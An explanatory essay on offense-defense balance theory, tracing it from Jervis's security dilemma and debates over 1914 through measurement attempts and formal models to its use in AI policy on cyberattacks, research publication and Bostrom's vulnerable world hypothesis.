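# Offense-Defense Balance Theory and Its Measurement Across AI Harms

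## What is the offense-defense balance, and what was it meant to explain?

The offense-defense balance is the ease of attacking relative to defending. Scholars of international relations developed the idea to explain why wars and arms races are frequent in some periods and rarer in others, even though states never have a government above them to keep the peace. They argued that war becomes more likely when technology and geography make conquest easier. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its classic form in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Writers on artificial intelligence have since used it to argue about whether society can withstand widely available AI.

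### The security dilemma

Jervis wanted to explain why states that are all content with the status quo can still end up arming against each other. He attributed this to the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors, but governments seldom have such a harmless way to protect themselves.

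Before 1914, for example, Britain depended on imports and held an overseas empire, so it needed a navy strong enough to keep the shipping lanes open. But such a navy could also raid a rival's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies, whatever Britain intended. Germany then built a powerful fleet, which the British saw as a weapon of invasion. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German navy was an instrument against Britain, but thought the British tended to forget that their own navy already had German trade and colonies at its mercy.

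The security dilemma can arise without greed, though greed can make it worse. A government that is content today may be replaced by one that isn't, and no leader can bind a successor, so a prudent neighbor gives more weight to what a state's ships could do than to its assurances.

By this reasoning, war should be constant, and Jervis asked why we are not all dead. He answered that the dilemma is much more severe in some conditions than in others, and that two variables explain much of the difference.

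### Whether attack is easier, and whether anyone can tell

The first variable is the offense-defense balance. Jervis writes that offense has the advantage when "it is easier to destroy the other's army and take its territory" than to defend one's own. The balance depends mainly on technology and geography. Oceans, mountains and fortifications slow attackers and expose them as they cross, while mobile heavy guns help them get through.

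Jervis split the balance into two questions, one about money and one about timing. The first is how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 cents is enough. If the rival adds $100 million to its forces, the state can restore its safety with $50 million. If that worries the rival, it can respond with $25 million. Each response is half the last, so total new spending stays below $200 million. If offsetting a dollar instead takes two dollars, the responses double from $100 million to $200 million to $400 million, and spending can grow without limit. Jervis therefore expected arms races where offense has the advantage, and thought that satisfied states could mostly avoid them where defense does.

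The timing question is whether a state does better to strike with the forces it already has or to wait. *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), by the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, gives an example in which one state has twice the forces of its neighbor, and a surprise attack by the neighbor would reverse the ratio. If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to conquer, the surprise attack achieves little, because neither state can conquer the other before or after it. If one and a half times is enough, the neighbor could be conquered before the attack but can conquer the other state after it. Both governments can work this out, and each knows that the other can, so in a crisis each has a reason to attack before the other does.

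Jervis's second variable is whether defensive forces can be distinguished from offensive ones. By his test, a weapon is purely defensive if it can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's land. Forts meet this test. So did Russia's choice of a wider railroad gauge than its neighbors used, which complicated supply for any invader and would have done the same for Russia if it invaded them. Most weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles have to wait for enemy planes to come to them, but they can also shield an advancing army. Diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time on this problem, and the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga decided that the answer depended on whether one was holding the weapon or facing it.

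Jervis was less pessimistic. He agreed that in many cases offensive and defensive forces can't be clearly distinguished, but he thought they sometimes can, and that this then matters more than which side has the advantage. A defensive advantage only eases the security dilemma, while a visible difference between offensive and defensive forces nearly eliminates it. A peaceful state can then buy defenses without alarming other states, and a state that starts buying offensive forces gives its neighbors warning.

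Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Forces for attack and defense look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and attacking is the best way to protect what one has. | The security dilemma exists, but each state's arms add more to its own safety than they take from others. Peaceful states can often live with each other. |
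| **Forces for attack and defense can be told apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression may succeed. Peaceful states can act differently from aggressors and get warning of attack. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy forces for attack, and aggressors reveal themselves. |

Jervis thought that most of history belonged in the top right box, because attacking is usually harder than defending, but the armies and mobile guns that support fortifications can also support an invasion. His predictions are grimmest for the top left box, where arms races intensify, striking first is an advantage, and crises escalate into war. Because states there expect wars to be short, they keep large standing forces, recruit allies in advance, and readily interpret ambiguous behavior as hostile.

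George Quester had published a book on the same subject a year earlier, *Offense and Defense in the International System* (1977). He asked when a military situation rewards striking first in a crisis and when a country does better to let the other side begin, in land, naval, air and guerrilla war. Harvard's Belfer Center opens its anthology of the debate with Jervis and Quester. James Fearon, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997), calls Quester's book pioneering, though better at generating hypotheses than at testing them.

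### The First World War

Jervis put Europe in 1914 close to the worst of his four worlds, but he thought it could have been in the best one if its leaders had understood the weapons they already owned.

Prussia's wars of the 1860s and 1870–71 had been quick and decisive, with fairly limited losses, and observers assumed the next war would be the same. Van Evera's *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984) collects statements by soldiers and politicians from the following decades. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, spoke of a "brief storm." General Joffre, the French chief of staff, said in 1912 that his army "no longer knows any other law than the offensive." British officers, who had recently faced entrenched riflemen in the Boer War, wrote that superior morale would carry the attack through.

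Some of them did try to reason about the technology. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, argued that faster-firing guns must help the attacker. If two thousand men attack one thousand and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire a thousand more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, they fire ten thousand more. But the attackers' advantage is still two to one, and Foch assumed that both sides were equally easy to hit. In practice, the defenders lay behind cover while the attackers walked toward them over open ground.

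That difference led to stalemate and horrendous casualties on the Western Front. Machine guns, accurate rifles, barbed wire and trenches gave defenders a large advantage at any point of attack. Defenders could then bring up reserves by rail faster than attackers, who could not use the enemy's railroads because retreating armies tore up the track and gauges differed from country to country.

The mistaken belief affected events before the fighting began. According to Jervis, each side thought that whoever moved first could advance far enough to disrupt the other's mobilization, and each knew the other thought so too. Had they judged the balance correctly, each army would have hurried to its own trenches, which would have threatened nobody. Jervis allows that war might still have come, but without the same time pressure.

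Historians have since challenged this account. Lieber (2007), *The New History of World War I*, uses newly available evidence to argue that German leaders went to war "with eyes wide open." Lieber contends that they wanted to dominate the continent, expected a long and bloody struggle, and were not driven by fear that their enemies would attack first. Jack Snyder disputed this reading in Snyder and Lieber (2008), *Correspondence*. The older account was not entirely uniform either, since Jervis had noted that Bethmann Hollweg, who spoke of a "brief storm," feared what the war would bring.

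If Lieber is right, the case is much weaker evidence that a false belief in the offensive caused the war. This matters because the theory relies heavily on the case. Fearon had already complained that 1914 was both the main source of the hypotheses and their main test. It still seems safe to conclude, more modestly, that many influential people in several countries expected attack to succeed on ground where it mostly failed, so beliefs about the balance have to be established separately from the balance itself.

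### Imagined advantages

Van Evera built his general theory around that gap. His 1998 article lists ten ways in which easy conquest leads to war. Several involve temptation and fear. States seize what they can, expand to reach borders they can defend, and resist each other's gains more fiercely because a small loss may lead to a fatal one. First strikes become more advantageous, as do preventive wars, because a declining state can still overrun its rising rival. Governments present each other with faits accomplis, negotiate less and hide more, and arms races speed up. The condition also reinforces itself, because states that think offense is strong buy offensive forces and stand by reckless allies they cannot risk losing.

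He argues that all ten follow just as well from the mere belief that conquest is easy. Comparing Europe's wars since 1789 with the balance in each period, he finds that war correlates closely with the perceived balance but only loosely with the actual one. The perceived advantage of offense reached its all-time high in the years before 1914. He considers actual offense dominance rare and "more often imagined than real." He counts only two occasions since 1789 on which an unprovoked aggressor overran a great power (France in 1870–71 and 1940), and six on which the victim's own belligerence had provoked the aggressor.

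These results deserve some caution because the scores for each period are Van Evera's own estimates, and they mix military factors with diplomatic ones such as whether Britain was willing to intervene on the continent. Fearon looks more narrowly at military technology and organization and gets nearly the opposite result. He finds that war in Europe was more common before the French Revolution, when defense was stronger, than in the century after Napoleon. He suggests this is because a king can fight over border provinces without much risk to his throne when defense is strong, but may win or lose everything when offense is strong, a bet that even greedy rulers dislike. Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that history offers very few examples of leaders who reasoned this way.

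A later formal model also complicates the claim that offensive advantage is bad for everyone. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Their welfare is highest when defense has a large advantage, because keeping the peace then requires few arms. As the balance shifts toward offense, their welfare follows a U-shape, falling at first but eventually rising again.

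### A definition

Some of this disagreement comes from people using one phrase for several things. Van Evera calls a period "offense dominant" when conquest is easier than usual, even though in his view it is nearly always still harder than defense. Others use "offensive advantage" for any situation in which a particular attacker is likely to win. To avoid this confusion, Fearon compares what a state can expect, after costs, from attacking its neighbor (A) with what the same state can expect if the neighbor attacks it (D). Anything that raises A − D shifts the balance toward offense. A bigger army may raise A and D by the same amount, in which case it changes the balance of power but not the offense-defense balance. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann later expressed the relative ease of offense and defense as a ratio of costs.

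From here on, the offense-defense balance means the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them, for a stated objective, kind of conflict and set of actors. Unless all three are stated, the same facts can support opposite conclusions about which side has the advantage.

Nuclear weapons show why the offense-defense balance depends on the attacker's objective. Jervis observes that if an attacker wants to destroy cities, no defense is possible. If it wants to conquer a nuclear-armed rival and keep what it has taken, attack makes no sense, because the victim can destroy the attacker in return. The same weapons therefore strongly favor offense for the first aim and defense for the second.

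In the summer of 1914, the pressure to strike first depended on the kind of conflict. On land, both sides believed in the quick offensive, and the pressure to strike first set their armies moving. At sea, the same governments knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications protected a fleet in harbor, so each navy prepared to defend itself and had no such pressure to attack.

Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, points out that the balance may differ for the world as a whole, for a region and for a single pair of states. Two countries separated by a sea have a harder time invading each other than two that share a plain, even if all four have the same equipment. The balance also depends on what each side has learned to do with its equipment. An army that works out how to use tanks before its neighbors do may win by attacking them. Fearon notes that once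 the neighbors have caught up, the same tanks may favor the defender.

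## Could scholars of war define and measure it?

In *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984), Jack Levy, a political scientist who compiles data on wars between great powers, reviewed how scholars had used the concept of an offense-defense balance. He concluded that it was too vague and broad to be useful in theoretical work.

Scholars struggled to define and measure the offense-defense balance partly because they used the term to mean different things. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* lists several meanings, including the ease of conquering territory, the characteristics of weapons, and the resources an attacker needs to overcome a defender. Other writers meant the advantage of striking first. These definitions can give opposite answers about the same situation. For example, two countries might face each other across a fortified mountain range,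 each with all its bombers parked in the open on a few airfields. Neither can conquer the other, so defense has a large advantage under the conquest definition. But whichever country bombs first destroys the other's air force, so offense has the advantage under the first-strike definition.

Levy also saw a risk of circular reasoning. Quincy Wright, an earlier scholar of war, had suggested judging the balance in hindsight, by whether violence had brought about political change. Fearon reports Levy's reply that nobody could then use the balance to predict that aggressors will win, because it would already be measured by whether they won. It could still legitimately be used to predict how often wars break out.

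Van Evera's broad version, which counts diplomacy as well as military factors, faced a similar objection. If peaceful diplomacy is part of "defensive advantage," then the claim that defensive advantage brings peace is close to true by definition. According to an Air University Press review of a collection of the main articles, Richard Betts and other critics attacked the "gross megavariable" that results from combining so many factors.

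### A ratio of costs

Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann tried to repair the concept in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998). They define the balance as the amount an attacker would have to spend to take a defender's territory, divided by the amount the defender has spent on its forces. A higher ratio favors defense.

In a hypothetical case, the defender's army costs $10 billion and the attacker needs $15 billion to beat it, so the cost ratio is 1.5. Both countries then adopt a new kind of mine, and the attacker now needs $30 billion, which doubles the ratio to 3. An attacker with $50 billion can still win, but only because it is rich enough to outspend the defender three to one. The cost ratio is roughly the inverse of the one in Jervis's question about money. If 50 cents of defense offsets a dollar of offense, the cost ratio is 2.

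Lynn-Jones had defended a narrower version in 1995, in which only technology moves the balance. Glaser and Kaufmann let in more. They count geography, and also the size of the forces, because a large army leaves fewer gaps along a border. They count nationalism, which makes people fight harder for their own land and resist occupation. And they count how easily a conqueror can put captured resources to work, since factories that produce for their new owner help pay for the next conquest. They leave out alliances, which Van Evera includes. Fearon gives a good reason for leaving them out: states may band together precisely because they fear an offensive technology, and a measure that adds the alliance to the technology hides what caused what. (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe later generalized the ratio to cover attacks other than invasion.)

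The ratio applies to a particular pair of states and concerns the result of a whole war, so an attacker that wins the first battle but loses the war has failed. It sets aside differences in military skill and, most importantly, assumes that both sides choose the best strategy and forces available to them.

Without this optimality assumption, any blunder would count as a change in the balance. Fearon uses nuclear weapons as an example. They make conquest close to hopeless when hidden in submarines, but they invite a first strike when carried by bombers lined up on exposed airfields. It would be odd to conclude from the bombers that nuclear weapons favor offense, when the problem is only that a government deployed them badly.

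But Europe's generals in 1914 did not choose the best strategy, so a ratio calculated on the assumption that they did would have shown a strong defensive advantage and would not have helped predict what they were about to do. Fearon concludes that the right measure depends on the purpose. Judging a technology requires assuming that everyone uses it well, whereas predicting what governments will do requires looking at the doctrines they actually have. He adds that the best strategy may not be unique. If the best reply to an offensive deployment is another offensive deployment, and the best reply to a defensive one is defensive, then the same weapons support two stable situations, and the technology alone does not determine which one the two states end up in.

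Glaser and Kaufmann answered critics who said the balance can't be measured by arguing that defense ministries already measure it. Military planners carry out net assessments, which estimate how one country's forces would fare against another's in a given war. A planner who can say whether a certain army would break through can also say how large an army the attacker would need, and what that army would cost. This method doesn't require classifying weapons such as tanks as offensive or defensive.

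This definition seems right but limited. It makes measurement possible in principle, but only through a separate study of each pair of states. Fearon notes that Glaser and Kaufmann give up on a single balance for the whole international system, which is awkward for a theory meant to explain why some eras see more war than others. Lynn-Jones reports that other critics argued that the definition ignores how the two sides' choices interact in war and does not actually separate the balance from power and skill.

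### Weapons and how armies use them

Net assessment is also only as good as the theory of combat behind it. In *The State of Knowledge on the Determinants of Offensiveness and Defensiveness*, Biddle (1989) searched military thought from Sun Tzu to the 1980s arms control debates for such a theory. He found "little or no existing body of systematic, falsifiable theory" on what makes a ground force good at attacking or defending.

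Even the founders of modern military thought had disagreed about whether attack or defense has the advantage. Carl von Clausewitz, writing after the Napoleonic Wars, held that defense is the stronger form of war. He argued that an invader weakens as it advances, because it has to garrison what it takes and guard a lengthening supply line. Eventually it has just enough strength left to defend itself, and the defender should then counterattack. His contemporary Antoine-Henri Jomini wrote in 1838 that for a single operation the offensive is almost always advantageous, because the attacker chooses where to mass its troops.

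Biddle drew three candidate theories from this literature. One attributes offensive strength to the share of "offensive" weapons in an army. Another attributes it to how many troops the attacker has for each defender and how thinly the defenders are spread. The third, which he went on to develop, attributes it to how commanders use their forces. Defenders are hard to beat when they arrange their troops in several layers and keep reserves for a counterattack, and easier to beat when they put everyone in a thin line at the front and wait.

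His later book *Military Power* (2004) tests this against battles in which technology and tactics lead to different predictions. In March 1918, German troops with hardly any tanks broke through the kind of trenches and machine guns that had stopped almost every attack since 1914. In July 1944, near Caen, British armored divisions had air superiority and many more tanks than the Germans, but failed to break through a deep defense. Anyone judging by the equipment would have expected the opposite result in both battles.

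Glaser and Kaufmann assume good tactics on both sides, so nothing here contradicts them, but that assumption makes their ratio less useful. If armies with similar equipment differ this much in how well they use it, a cost ratio that assumes good tactics may explain only a small part of who wins.

The history of the tank supports Biddle's side. In 1940, Germany put nearly all its armor into ten independent divisions that could race ahead of the infantry. France spread more of its tanks among infantry units and fell in weeks. At Kursk in 1943, the Soviet army stopped German tanks with a layered defense. In the 1970s and 1980s, the front between NATO and the Warsaw Pact had many tanks, yet Fearon points out that analysts commonly thought defense had the advantage there.

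Lieber's *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000) examined the common rule that inventions that improve mobility help attackers while inventions that improve firepower help defenders. He looked at railroads, the new rifles and artillery of the nineteenth century, tanks, and nuclear weapons. He found that the rule poorly explained who won, and that beliefs about the balance had little to do with decisions to go to war. Four technologies are a small sample, but supporters of the theory mention these most, so the rule should have fit them well.

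The best-known number in this field, an old rule of thumb that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength to break through, is no more reliable. John Mearsheimer and Joshua Epstein argued over it in the journal *International Security* in the late 1980s because it affected estimates of whether NATO could stop a Soviet invasion. Epstein objected that attackers had often won with much less. Mearsheimer answered that the rule applies at the point of attack, between forces of similar quality.

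Because of that qualification, an attacker can satisfy the three-to-one rule without outnumbering the defender overall. Suppose two armies of 100,000 face each other across ten sectors, and the defender puts 10,000 in each. The attacker can hold nine sectors with 7,000 apiece and send the other 37,000 into the tenth, where it outnumbers the defender by 3.7 to one. If the defender instead holds each sector with 7,000 and keeps 30,000 in reserve, and the reserves arrive in time, the attacker's 37,000 meet 37,000. The numbers and weapons are the same in both cases, so the result depends on deployment and speed.

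Even where the three-to-one rule applies, a three-to-one advantage does not guarantee success. In the Second Battle of Champagne in 1915, the French had that advantage locally in both men and artillery but failed to break the German line.

### Counting wars

Another approach sets aside individual weapons and tests the theory's main prediction, that war is more common when offense has the advantage. This still requires scoring how much each period favored offense, which Fearon thought virtually impossible to do from technology. Someone would have to decide, for instance, whether nineteenth-century railroads outweighed faster-firing rifles, and then average the answer over states in very different positions. He proposed looking at the wars themselves. Long wars of attrition that move the border a little indicate defensive advantage, and short wars with decisive battles indicate offensive advantage.

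He then compared two periods, using Levy's data.

| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power | 32 (0.22 a year) | 18 (0.18 a year) |
| Wars with great powers on both sides | 20 (0.14 a year) | 4 (0.04 a year) |
| Median length of wars involving a great power | 4 years | under 10 months |
| Average battle deaths in those wars | 152,070 | 38,620 |

By this measure offense was stronger in the later period, yet wars between great powers were less than a third as frequent. He also found two patterns that fit the theory. Distance favors defenders, and 59 of the 67 wars between states since 1815 were between neighbors or states less than 150 miles apart by water. Great powers fought no major wars with each other for decades after nuclear weapons arrived. Neither pattern is decisive, because neighbors also have more to quarrel about, and wars between great powers had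 already been getting rarer for centuries.

Fearon used a small calculation to illustrate his explanation that rulers avoid wars in which they could lose everything. Suppose a ruler values territory at the square root of the share he holds, so that losing his last province hurts him more than gaining an extra one pleases him. If total victory and total defeat are equally likely, war has an expected value of 0.5, the same as peacefully holding a quarter of the territory. If a stalemate that splits the territory evenly is as likely as either of those outcomes, the expected value rises to 0.57, and he won't accept less than 32% of the territory. Two such rulers would both prefer any division between 25–75 and 75–25 to an all-or-nothing war. When stalemate is possible, the range shrinks to between 32–68 and 68–32, which makes bargaining more likely to fail.

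Between 1648 and the French Revolution, no great-power monarch lost the throne after a war. But from 1815 to 1975, according to a study Fearon cites, 44% of regimes that started a war and lost it fell violently during the war or within three years of its end.

The weak point in Fearon's argument is his measure of the offense-defense balance. He admits that an invention could make both total victory and total defeat more likely without helping attackers more than defenders. Wars would then get shorter, and his method would wrongly record a shift toward offense. The later period also contains only four wars between great powers. His data seriously weaken the claim that offensive advantage reliably brings war, but they are not enough to show that it brings peace.

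Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, later used more formal statistics to test the claim that the balance is the "master key" to war and peace. They examined whether shifts in the balance helped predict the number of wars and militarized disputes across the whole international system over time. Their results cast doubt on the theory and indicated that rival theories of international relations have important explanatory power.

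Adams (2003), in *Attack and Conquer?*, got the opposite result. She studied great powers and nuclear states from 1800 to 1997 and found that the technological balance significantly predicted both attack and conquest. Her design differs in ways that may matter. She infers from technology whether offense or defense dominated, and she adds deterrence as a third possibility, whereas Fearon counted nuclear weapons as a gain for defense.

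Glaser and Kaufmann would object to giving the whole international system a single score, so the negative result of Gortzak and colleagues is weaker evidence against their version of the theory than against Van Evera's. Overall, the statistics count against the "master key" but do not rule out the more modest claim that technology affects who attacks whom and whether they succeed.

Scholars disagreed about what to do next. At a conference at Harvard in 2000, Dan Reiter argued that, without empirical support, it was time to give up the theory. Lynn-Jones, who had defended the theory five years earlier, recommended giving up only the search for a single offense-defense balance. He thought there were several theories, with different causes and effects, and that scholars should test each one separately.

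### When the middle is worst

Even if someone could measure the balance, it would still be unclear which direction is better, because of the U-shape that Daniel Bressler, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe found in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (first posted in 2021, revised in 2024).

The model starts with two identical states. Each has resources worth 1 per period, spends *a* of that on arms, and in peacetime gets half of a disputed prize worth *v*. Each period counts for *d* times as much as the one before, where *d* is less than 1. Peace is then worth (1 − *a* + *v*/2) / (1 − *d*) to each state.

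A state that attacks wins with probability *p*, and the loser gets nothing from then on. The winner gets the whole prize and the loser's territory (worth *g*) and never has to buy arms again, but it bears the cost of the war, *c*. Attacking is worth 1 − *a* + *p* × [*v* − *c* + *d*(1 + *g*)] / (1 − *d*).

With invented values of *a* = 0.2, *v* = 0.4, *g* = 0.5, *c* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.9, peace is worth 10 and attacking is worth 0.8 + 14.5*p*, so attacking is better only if the chance of winning, *p*, is above 63%. Doubling the arms burden, *a*, to 0.4 lowers the value of peace to 8 and the threshold for attacking to 51%. With the original arms burden, no chance of winning justifies an attack once the losses from fighting, *c*, exceed 0.83, which is one way to represent nuclear weapons.

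The probability *p* comes from a contest success function, a formula that calculates the attacker's expected success from what each side invests. The offense-defense balance enters the formula as a single number that covers everything except the amount of arms, including doctrine, nationalism and psychology. This is convenient for theory, but it defines the balance as whatever remains after accounting for spending, so the formula provides no independent way to measure the balance.

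In the fuller versions of the model, states choose how heavily to arm, and this produces the U-shape. As a large defensive advantage shrinks, each state needs more arms to deter the other, until peace breaks down. The worst wars come when attackers and defenders are evenly matched, because an extra soldier then does most to change the result, so both sides spend heavily. If offense improves further, having the larger army matters less than attacking. Spending falls, wars take fewer campaigns to finish, and welfare recovers, though not to its original level.

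Bressler and colleagues point to Japan, where warlords who could not hold large territories fought for more than a century, until new technology and organization let three successive leaders unify the country. In China, after siege weapons improved, the state of Qin ended more than two centuries of war with a nine-year campaign.

This is a useful correction, but the model measures welfare by the payoffs of states, which may not capture the harm to people in the states that Qin conquered.

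A conquered state drops out with a payoff of zero, and its people's deaths count only through the cost of the war. Bressler and colleagues also urge caution, because unifying by federation brings the same benefits without the fighting, and governments often start wars that they wrongly expect to be short, as Japan did in Korea in 1592 and Iraq did in Iran in 1980. Much of the recovery also depends on conquest ending the contest permanently, so there is little reason to expect a similar recovery where attackers cannot absorb their victims, as in burglary.

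### Measuring a balance outside war

Scholars of war had few cases and could not run experiments. Researchers who study burglary or computer intrusion may be able to hire skilled attackers, give them a budget, and record what it costs them to get in. Those records would come much closer to measuring Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio than anything available for 1914.

The optimality problem remains. Testing well-maintained defenses measures the balance when defenders use them well, while surveying the defenses people actually have, including those they leave unused, measures the current balance. Both are worth knowing, but researchers cannot report one as the other. The gap between them may matter more than either, since better habits can close it without new technology.

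Military history gives a good reason to distrust success rates as a measure of how easy it is to attack. Great powers that started wars won slightly more than half of them before 1800, and 73.6% of them in the nineteenth century. Fearon suggests the rate rose because losing had become more dangerous, which led leaders to attack only when they had better odds. On this explanation, attacking need not have become easier.

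## How did the idea enter AI policy, and what is it used to argue?

The idea reached AI policy through computer security. In *Defending a New Domain* (2010), William Lynn, then the US deputy secretary of defense, wrote that attackers had the upper hand in cyberspace, and many officials and scholars agreed. Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security, objected in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that nobody can judge this for cyberspace as a whole, because so much depends on the skills of the two organizations involved. She estimated that Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear facilities, very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. But each side probably valued the stakes at around a hundred times what it spent, so she doubted that cost influenced their decisions much.

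Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford, co-wrote several of the works that applied the idea to AI. He and Ben Garfinkel published *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), which uses the same reasoning to analyze invasions and the search for software flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) then applied it to drone swarms and to AI tools that find software flaws. They were still writing mainly about states, which might arm faster and fight more if AI favored attackers. They also warned that forecasts of the balance often fail, because a new kind of weapon usually calls for new tactics, which armies learn partly by trial and error in war. They were more hopeful about predicting what happens when both sides get more of a weapon they already have.

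### From states to society

Other writers on AI worried more about criminals and terrorists, and the meaning of the balance changed to fit. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations. They define the balance as "the relative advantage between attackers and defenders in a given domain." When it shifts toward defenders, attacks become costlier or less consequential.

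The words "less consequential" depart from the theory of war, in which an army that takes a province has won. But a criminal who locks a hospital's computers does little harm if the hospital can restore them from backups within an hour.

When the outcome is harm instead of territory, the number of attempted attacks matters as well as their success rate. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and defenders stop 99% of them, so 10 succeed. AI then makes attacks so easy to launch that criminals make 100,000 attempts, while better defenses stop 99.9%. Each attempt is now a tenth as likely to succeed, but 100 succeed instead of 10. Anyone tracking only the success rate would report a shift toward defense, even though the public suffered ten times the harm.

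Deterrence is also weaker, because the threat of retaliation that protects nuclear-armed states works only against attackers who can be located and have something to lose. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that terrorist groups may be more willing than states to attack power grids and hospitals because they are less accountable and fear retaliation less.

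Defenders against a cyberattack have no commander who can shift resources to the point of attack, as a general can move reserves. The software company writes the repair, the hospital decides whether to install it, and the patients suffer if it doesn't. Bengio and colleagues point out that the benefits of stronger defenses are spread so widely that each party tends to spend too little on them. They add that defenders in critical sectors hesitate to adopt AI tools that nobody can certify as reliable, a concern attackers don't share. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, similarly argues that attackers who don't mind collateral damage lose less than defenders do when their AI fails.

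This makes Glaser and Kaufmann's assumption that both sides act optimally much harder to justify, because it would have to hold for millions of companies and households that don't coordinate with each other.

The security dilemma, which the theory began with, mostly doesn't arise here, since nobody feels threatened when, for example, a hospital repairs its servers. But Jervis's question of whether anyone can tell defensive tools from offensive ones still applies, because the same program can find a software flaw for someone who wants to fix it or someone who wants to exploit it. So much of the argument in AI policy is about who should have such tools and when.

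### Publishing research

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, and held back the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. Critics answered with arguments from computer security, where people who discover a flaw usually warn the software's maker before publishing it. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and released their copy to show that withholding it was futile. A team at the University of Washington built a fake news generator called Grover and published it, arguing that defenders need to study the attack.

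In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether this reasoning carries over to AI. They apply the balance to a piece of knowledge by comparing how much it helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. They consider whether attackers would have learned it anyway and whether attackers can use it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. For defenders, they consider whether a remedy exists and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

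Publishing a software flaw works well for defenders because programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Publishing a flaw in a physical lock works badly because the lock is much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of offices and apartment buildings, and the only complete remedy was to replace those systems, one building at a time. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publication is worse still for defenders in nuclear engineering, since the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help them build better bunkers.

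Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often be harder to fix than software flaws because it exploits social habits. For example, criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can change the fact that people recognize each other by voice. Detection also has limits. Grover's developers found that when they first filtered its generated articles through their own detector, the ones that got past were harder to catch unless they retrained the detector on many of them.

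They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases. They did not count the other benefits of open science, which might outweigh the harm. They also conceded that a company like Facebook, which has its own AI researchers, may well make the relevant discovery before its attackers do. Their case is therefore strongest where the defenders are ordinary people, who can neither discover the problem nor quickly change how they live.

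### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would follow if defenders had no remedy at all. Atomic bombs need material that is very hard to make, but Bostrom imagined that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to build one from common household items. In his scenario, secrecy would eventually have failed, and the police could not have confiscated all the ingredients.

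Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" proposes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. In today's world, he writes, states can't reliably stop individuals from acting in secret, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

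Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to that last group, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Even certain punishment would not deter them. He argues that halving their number would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a catastrophe would take. If the number required could fall anywhere in a range of three to six powers of ten, with each power equally likely, halving the group covers only 0.3 of one power, or 5–10% of the range.

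He recommends speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protection comes first or soon after. But he says this can't solve the problem if destruction keeps its advantage even when all technology is fully developed. Stopping every such person would then require extremely effective policing, and he describes a version in which everyone wears a camera and microphone that AI monitors continuously. This system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

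Bostrom's case for monitoring everyone depends on a technology that is cheap, widely available, enormously destructive and impossible to defend against. If any of these conditions fails, most of the case fails too. Bostrom also deliberately says almost nothing about the dangers of such surveillance.

### Building defenses first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, agrees with putting protective technologies first but rejects the surveillance. In *d/acc*, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", Buterin (2025) quotes Bostrom's description of a wearable camera as an example of what he wants to avoid. He argues that the central authority is often the source of the danger. One of his examples is government-funded virus research, which he thinks may have started the Covid pandemic.

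Buterin believes that free societies do best where defense is easy. Where it is hard, he expects a war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest. In Bressler, Trager and Dafoe's model, rule by the strongest partly restores welfare, but Buterin would consider it the disaster.

He imagines success as a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months. Air filters already slow the virus and people carry cheap devices that detect it, so it is enough for 60% of them to follow basic precautions. Air filters also fit Jervis's idea of a purely defensive weapon, because they can't be used to spread infection. His plan depends on finding enough technologies like this and on people adopting them voluntarily. It helps less where the same tool can be used both to protect and to attack.

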